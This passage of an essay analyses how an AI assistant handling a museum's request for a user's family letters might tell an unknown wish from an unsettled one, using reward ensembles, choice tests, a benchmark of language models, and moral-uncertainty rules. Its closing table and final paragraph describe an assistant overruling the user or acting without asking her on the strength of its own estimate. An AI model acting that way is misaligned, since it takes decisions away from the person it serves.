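The last line guards against the scope problem that Mitsui found, in which models applied a vaguely worded rule to cases it was never meant to cover. The line about who chose matters even more once the assistant consults its own log. If the entry were only "letters: loan agreed", an assistant looking for evidence next month could take the loan as a sign that Mara likes to share family papers, raise its estimate, and lend the notebooks too. If she approves the loan at breakfast, the assistant should add her approval with its date and leave the original line unchanged.

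## Telling an unknown wish from an unsettled one

An assistant can send Mara an honest message without knowing whether she had a wish. Deciding whether to interrupt her, or what to tell the museum, is harder, because the estimation view and the no-answer view sometimes lead to different choices. It would help to know whether her wish about the museum's request is unknown or unsettled.

### What an optimiser's output leaves out

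Wang argues in the 2026 version of his paper that current AI agents can't tell an unknown wish from an unsettled one. He writes about incomplete preferences rather than cases the principal never considered, but his "identification problem" arises with both because it comes from how these agents choose.

Many agents combine several objectives into one score. A self-driving car's planner, for example, adds weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Suppose an agent books a holiday for someone torn between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Lisbon scores 8 for affordability and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 4 and 9. With equal weights, Lisbon averages 6 and Barcelona 6.5, so the agent books Barcelona, as it would for someone who firmly preferred it. A single score either puts one option ahead or makes the two exactly equal, so it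 can't represent someone who hasn't settled how they compare.

Other agents keep the objectives separate and compute a Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Both cities are on the front. But if one objective is saving lives and the other is dessert, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are also both on the front, and nobody finds that choice hard. The front also can't distinguish hard choices from ties. A shopper might find three apples and four oranges exactly as good as one apple and seven oranges, or might be unable to rank them, and both bundles are on the front either way. In the letters case, donating, declining and lending are all on the front, whether Mara's wish is hidden or unformed.

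An agent's own hesitation doesn't show whether a wish is unknown or unsettled. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 10/90 split about 0.47. Wang points out that a model may split its probability evenly because it lacks evidence, because the options are equally good or because they are incomparable. The assistant's 0.5 for Mara's wish has an entropy of 1 bit whether the wish is unknown or unsettled.

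A language model can also say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that the model is predicting how people talk about such choices, and that people's behaviour rarely shows what made a choice hard for them.

### Several models and a unanimity rule

As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models, each weighting the objectives slightly differently. The agent treats an option as preferred if all the models favour it, and treats the choice as hard if they disagree. Each model represents one permissible way of making the trade-off. Wang takes this idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a divided jury.

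To apply this to the letters, we can again use the two columns of the original table for history and privacy, and give five models different weights on history.

| Weight on history | Donate | Lend | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −6 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | −2 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4.6 | −2 |

The three models with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 all choose the loan, so an ensemble of those three would show no sign that the request is hard. Without the loan, two of them would decline and one would donate. They would still disagree if free copies for the family, worth two points, were added, so the ensemble passes the small improvement test. It would take more than four points to make all three donate. An ensemble of all five models disagrees even with the loan available.

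The result therefore depends on how far apart the designer sets the weights. The ensemble can also misreport ties. Suppose the shopper is indifferent between her two bundles because she puts a weight of exactly 0.6 on apples and 0.4 on oranges, which gives both bundles a score of 3.4. A model with a weight of 0.55 on apples ranks the bundle with more oranges higher, and one with 0.65 ranks the other higher. An ensemble containing both would report a hard choice, even though she doesn't mind which bundle she gets. For the ensemble to report the tie correctly, its designer would already have to know that only one weighting is right.

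Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. He contrasts it with robust optimisation, an engineering method that also considers many possible weights. Designers who use robust optimisation assume that one set of weights is correct but unknown, while those who use the ensemble assume that none is correct. But if two systems have the same weights and voting rule, the same choices will split the vote in both, whatever their designers believe about the weights.

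Checking whether the models converge as they get more evidence about Mara is not a reliable way to tell whether her wish is unknown or unsettled. The models may keep disagreeing about a wish she has formed because the new evidence is uninformative, like her unanswered letters from other archives. They may also converge when she is torn, if she has to pick an option every time. Suppose she says yes to half of all such requests. After 100 answers, a model that assumes a single preference can place her rate of saying yes at 50%, give or take about ten percentage points. After 10,000 answers, the margin is one point. Models trained on all those answers would agree almost perfectly that she is close to indifferent, although she has never been able to rank the two options.

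Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the more direct question of whether a choice would still be hard for someone who knew everything relevant to it. Choosing between two stocks would be easy for someone who knew their future prices, but sharing out scarce medical resources in a pandemic might still be hard with all the facts. The assistant never knows everything, but it can ask how learning one missing fact would change the choice. If learning whether the letters contain family secrets would make its models agree, it should try to find out before concluding that Mara's wish is unsettled. If no fact it can think of would make them agree, the case for an unsettled wish is stronger, though a diary it doesn't know about could still show otherwise.

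### Tests on the principal

Observing Mara's choices doesn't help much. Someone who chose Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or had no preference until they deliberated. Wang notes that the record of the choice is the same in all three cases. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) describes a similar finding in economic theory, where several models of imperfectly rational choice are indistinguishable from models of rational choice.

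Researchers can learn more by allowing more kinds of answer. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most of them chose almost consistently, and their choices typically revealed more than three cases of indifference. But picking two items together can also mean that someone can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues had their simulated person select both options for that reason.

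*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds "incomparable" as an answer distinct from "equal". In its model, this answer is most likely when one option is far ahead on one objective and far behind on another. Donating the letters fits, since it scores 14 points higher than declining on history and 16 points lower on privacy. But people may also call two options incomparable because they lack information or find the request ambiguous. The paper excludes those cases by assumption, and reports that practical systems discard such answers without separating their causes. Wang doubts that most people could use the label reliably, because they would have to distinguish incomparability from uncertainty and indifference.

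Adding a small improvement to one option helps to rule out indifference, but a person who has forgotten her wish can be just as unmoved by the improvement as one who never formed a wish. If Mara selects both "donate" and "decline", the assistant can add free copies to the donation and see whether she still selects both. Suppose she made a decision last year, wrote it in her diary and has forgotten what it was. She might say that the copies are nice but she would have to look at the diary.

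### Preferences that hold across frames

Another test is to reword or reorder the question. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, build a standard of welfare on this test. They rank one option above another for a person only if she never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the order of the options, the timing, the default or other conditions of choice, which economists often call frames.

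Suppose Mara would donate the letters if the assistant mentioned history first and keep them if it mentioned privacy first. Then neither option ranks above the other. If she would choose a donation with copies over a plain one in either order, the donation with copies ranks higher. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings contain no cycles. They also prove that their method never ranks an available alternative above an option the person chooses in a frame that counts, and that it ranks more pairs of options than any other method with this property. If every frame can occur with every set of options, and the person chooses consistently within each frame, one option ranks above another only when several "selves", one for each frame, all prefer it. The method then works like Wang's ensemble, with frames in place of weights.

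It also can't determine why the answers differ between frames. Mara could have a settled wish and still answer differently in each frame, just as answers about family income varied with the format of the question. Bernheim and Rangel don't try to resolve this, because they take choices as the guide to welfare without looking for objectives behind them.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to leave out frames that confuse or manipulate people, and warn that choices might be useless as a guide if every conceivable frame counted. But deciding what to leave out can bring the dispute back. A person may choose one thing a day in advance and another when the moment comes. Some will say that the earlier choice is free of temptation, and others that the person only appreciates the reward at the time. Bernheim and Rangel hold that the pattern of choices can't settle which side is right.

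In practice, an assistant also can't get a fresh answer from Mara in both orders, because she will have thought about the letters by the second time it asks. It could ask some users in one order and the rest in the other, but that would only show how common unstable answers are, not whether hers is unstable.

The relation also leaves out who makes the choice. Bernheim and Rangel do this deliberately, because a planner can't take guidance from a person's choices if "chosen by her" is part of what she chose. The omission is harmless when the choice is the colour of a car. But for Mara, giving the letters away herself may be quite different from learning that software gave them away, and on the no-answer view this difference matters most.

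### Language models and missing information

An assistant has to notice that it doesn't have the answer before it can tell an unknown wish from an unsettled one. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, all since overtaken by newer models. They used 3,360 prompts about preferences, with questions such as where an item came in someone's ranking or which of two bundles she would prefer. Only some of the prompts contained enough information to determine the answer. Each model answered 30 queries of each type.

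Suppose someone ranks sushi first, then burgers, jambalaya and tiramisu. Her ranking doesn't show whether she would prefer sushi with tiramisu or burgers with jambalaya, because the first meal contains both her favourite dish and her least favourite. When one bundle was better item by item, the models identified it 100% of the time in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and type of ranking, and 85% of the time in the other. When neither was, no model recognized this more than 20% of the time. The models usually chose the bundle containing the favourite item, even when that bundle held nothing else and the other held 20 items. Few responses stated this rule as an assumption, and counting those as correct raised no model's score by more than 17 percentage points.

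Letting the models write code didn't help with these comparisons, because they wrote the same assumption into their programs. Plain language didn't help either. When the rankings were written as a person's favourite foods, GPT-5.2 recognized none of the 60 unanswerable comparisons as unanswerable, though it got all 60 matched answerable ones right.

In another test, the models read 150 statements about a person's preferences among 100 items and then answered a question about one pair. A chain of statements connected the pair in only some cases. There was also a multiple-choice version with the option "not enough information".

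| Model | Chain exists, open answer | No chain, open answer | Chain exists, multiple choice | No chain, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

With open answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always found the chain when there was one and always invented an answer when there wasn't. It based some of its answers on how many other items each of the two beat. The two OpenAI models usually gave up before finding the chain, so their high scores on unanswerable questions are less impressive than they look. The extra option helped Gemini without any loss, but it led Claude to claim ignorance on most of the questions it had previously answered correctly. An assistant given the option of saying "she hasn't settled this" might overuse it in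 the same way.

Hosseini and colleagues call these cases "epistemic indeterminacy", meaning that information is missing. The diner may firmly prefer one of the two meals even though nobody recorded her preference. Their definitions also don't distinguish an item she hasn't ranked from one she can't compare. A model with a perfect score would therefore identify when it lacked an answer, but might still be unable to determine whether one existed.

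### Acting without knowing which view fits

An assistant that can't tell whether a wish is unknown or unsettled can still give some probability to there being no answer. That probability is hard to use, because calculating expected value requires a score for every possibility. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider the same problem for a person who gives some credence to a moral theory on which certain options are incomparable. They suggest filling in the missing comparisons in every coherent way and calculating the expected value each time. One option ranks above another only if its expected value is higher every time.

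Suppose the assistant puts the chance that Mara's wish is unsettled at 40%, and divides the other 60% equally between wanting the letters given and wanting them kept. The total weight on giving is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 if the assistant assigns all of the 40% to giving, and 0.3 if it assigns all of it to keeping. Lending is best at every weight between 0.25 and about 0.72, so it is best however the assistant assigns the 40%. The next table repeats this calculation for other probabilities that the wish is unsettled, with the rest still divided evenly.

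| Chance that there is no answer | Weight on giving | Answers the coherent-completion rule leaves open | Answers Caprice permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | Lend | Lend |
| 20% | 0.4 to 0.6 | Lend | Lend |
| 40% | 0.3 to 0.7 | Lend | Lend |
| 48% | 0.26 to 0.74 | Lend, donate | Lend, donate |
| 60% | 0.2 to 0.8 | All three | Donate, decline |
| 100% | 0 to 1 | All three | Donate, decline |

Caprice considers only the two ends of each range, because these are the two sharpenings. It forbids the loan if there is certainly no answer, but requires it if the chance of there being no answer is 40%. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the ban on compromise applies only if the assistant is more than 50% sure that there is no answer. None of the available tests can establish that, so an assistant in Mara's case would seldom have grounds for refusing to hedge.

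Such a probability could be estimated from surveys like the 1948 one about foreign reporters, in which about 36% of respondents would have answered differently if the questions had come in the other order. If Mara were like those respondents, the weight on giving would range from 0.37 to 0.73, the shares who said yes in the two orders. Lending and donating would remain open, but declining would be ruled out. At 0.73, the loan is worth only 0.14 points less than a donation, but at 0.37 it is worth 6.34 points more, which is a good reason to lend. The 36% is only a rough guide, since some people who changed their answers may have been misreporting a settled view, and some who gave the same answer twice may not have had a settled view.

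The rule needs a limit on how the assistant may fill the gap. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives 0.01% credence to a theory on which one person's wellbeing can't be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. One way of filling in the second theory makes the headache a trillion times more important, so the rule can't rank saving the lives above preventing the headache. They reply that the two theories don't share a scale and should first be rescaled so that their scores vary equally. The letters case has the same problem. If one way of completing Mara's values could score a donation at −10,000, a 1% chance that her wish was unsettled would outweigh near certainty that she wanted to give. The calculations above avoid this by filling the gap only with mixtures of the two existing columns.

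If Mara is reachable, the case for asking is strong even with a 40% chance that her wish is unsettled. With even odds, her reply is worth four points if she has a wish to report. Even if it is worth nothing otherwise, asking is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points, more than the one-point interruption. By this calculation alone, the assistant should ask as long as the chance of an unsettled wish is below 75%. Above that, the remaining reason to ask is that the decision is hers. Whatever the probability, the question should follow the precautions on wording and order, because the assistant can't rule out that it is helping to form the wish.

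Keeping her options open is still the best default, because more time helps whether her wish is unknown or unsettled. A standing rule to stay silent does worse. When the evidence is evenly balanced, declining remains an option only if her wish is more than 50% likely to be unsettled, and even then it isn't required.

The honest message to Mara is the same whatever the probability, but the assistant could also ask whether she had thought about the letters before. Her answer would help it judge how often her wishes are unsettled, though she may be mistaken, because people tend to remember having already held the opinions they hold now.

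### Whether the difference matters in practice

If the same loan, question and message suit both views, developers can ignore the distinction in many cases, but not all.

| Situation | If her wish is unknown | If her wish is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is best on every candidate wish | Give that answer | Give that answer |
| The museum offers more time at no loss | Accept | Accept |
| She misunderstands the terms of the loan | Correct her | Correct her |
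| The assistant is 95% sure what she would say, and asking takes away one point | Don't ask | Ask if the matter is important enough to be hers to decide |
| She often misjudges what she wants | Overrule her if the assistant's estimate is better | Let her decide, since she has no wish to misjudge |
| Her reply contradicts her old diary | Treat both as evidence of her wish | Remind her of the diary, then follow her decision |
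| She approves the next morning | Raise the estimate slightly | Treat the matter as settled from then on |

The first three rows cover a large share of an assistant's work. The two views differ mainly when the assistant is confident in its forecast or thinks it knows Mara better than she knows herself, which will happen more often as models improve.

An estimator that gave more than 0.2 points for letting Mara decide would also ask her at 95% confidence. But no amount of evidence about whether she would want the letters given away could justify those points, which would have to be based on what she wants done about decisions she hasn't made. An estimator built without them would give the letters away even if she was free to answer the phone.
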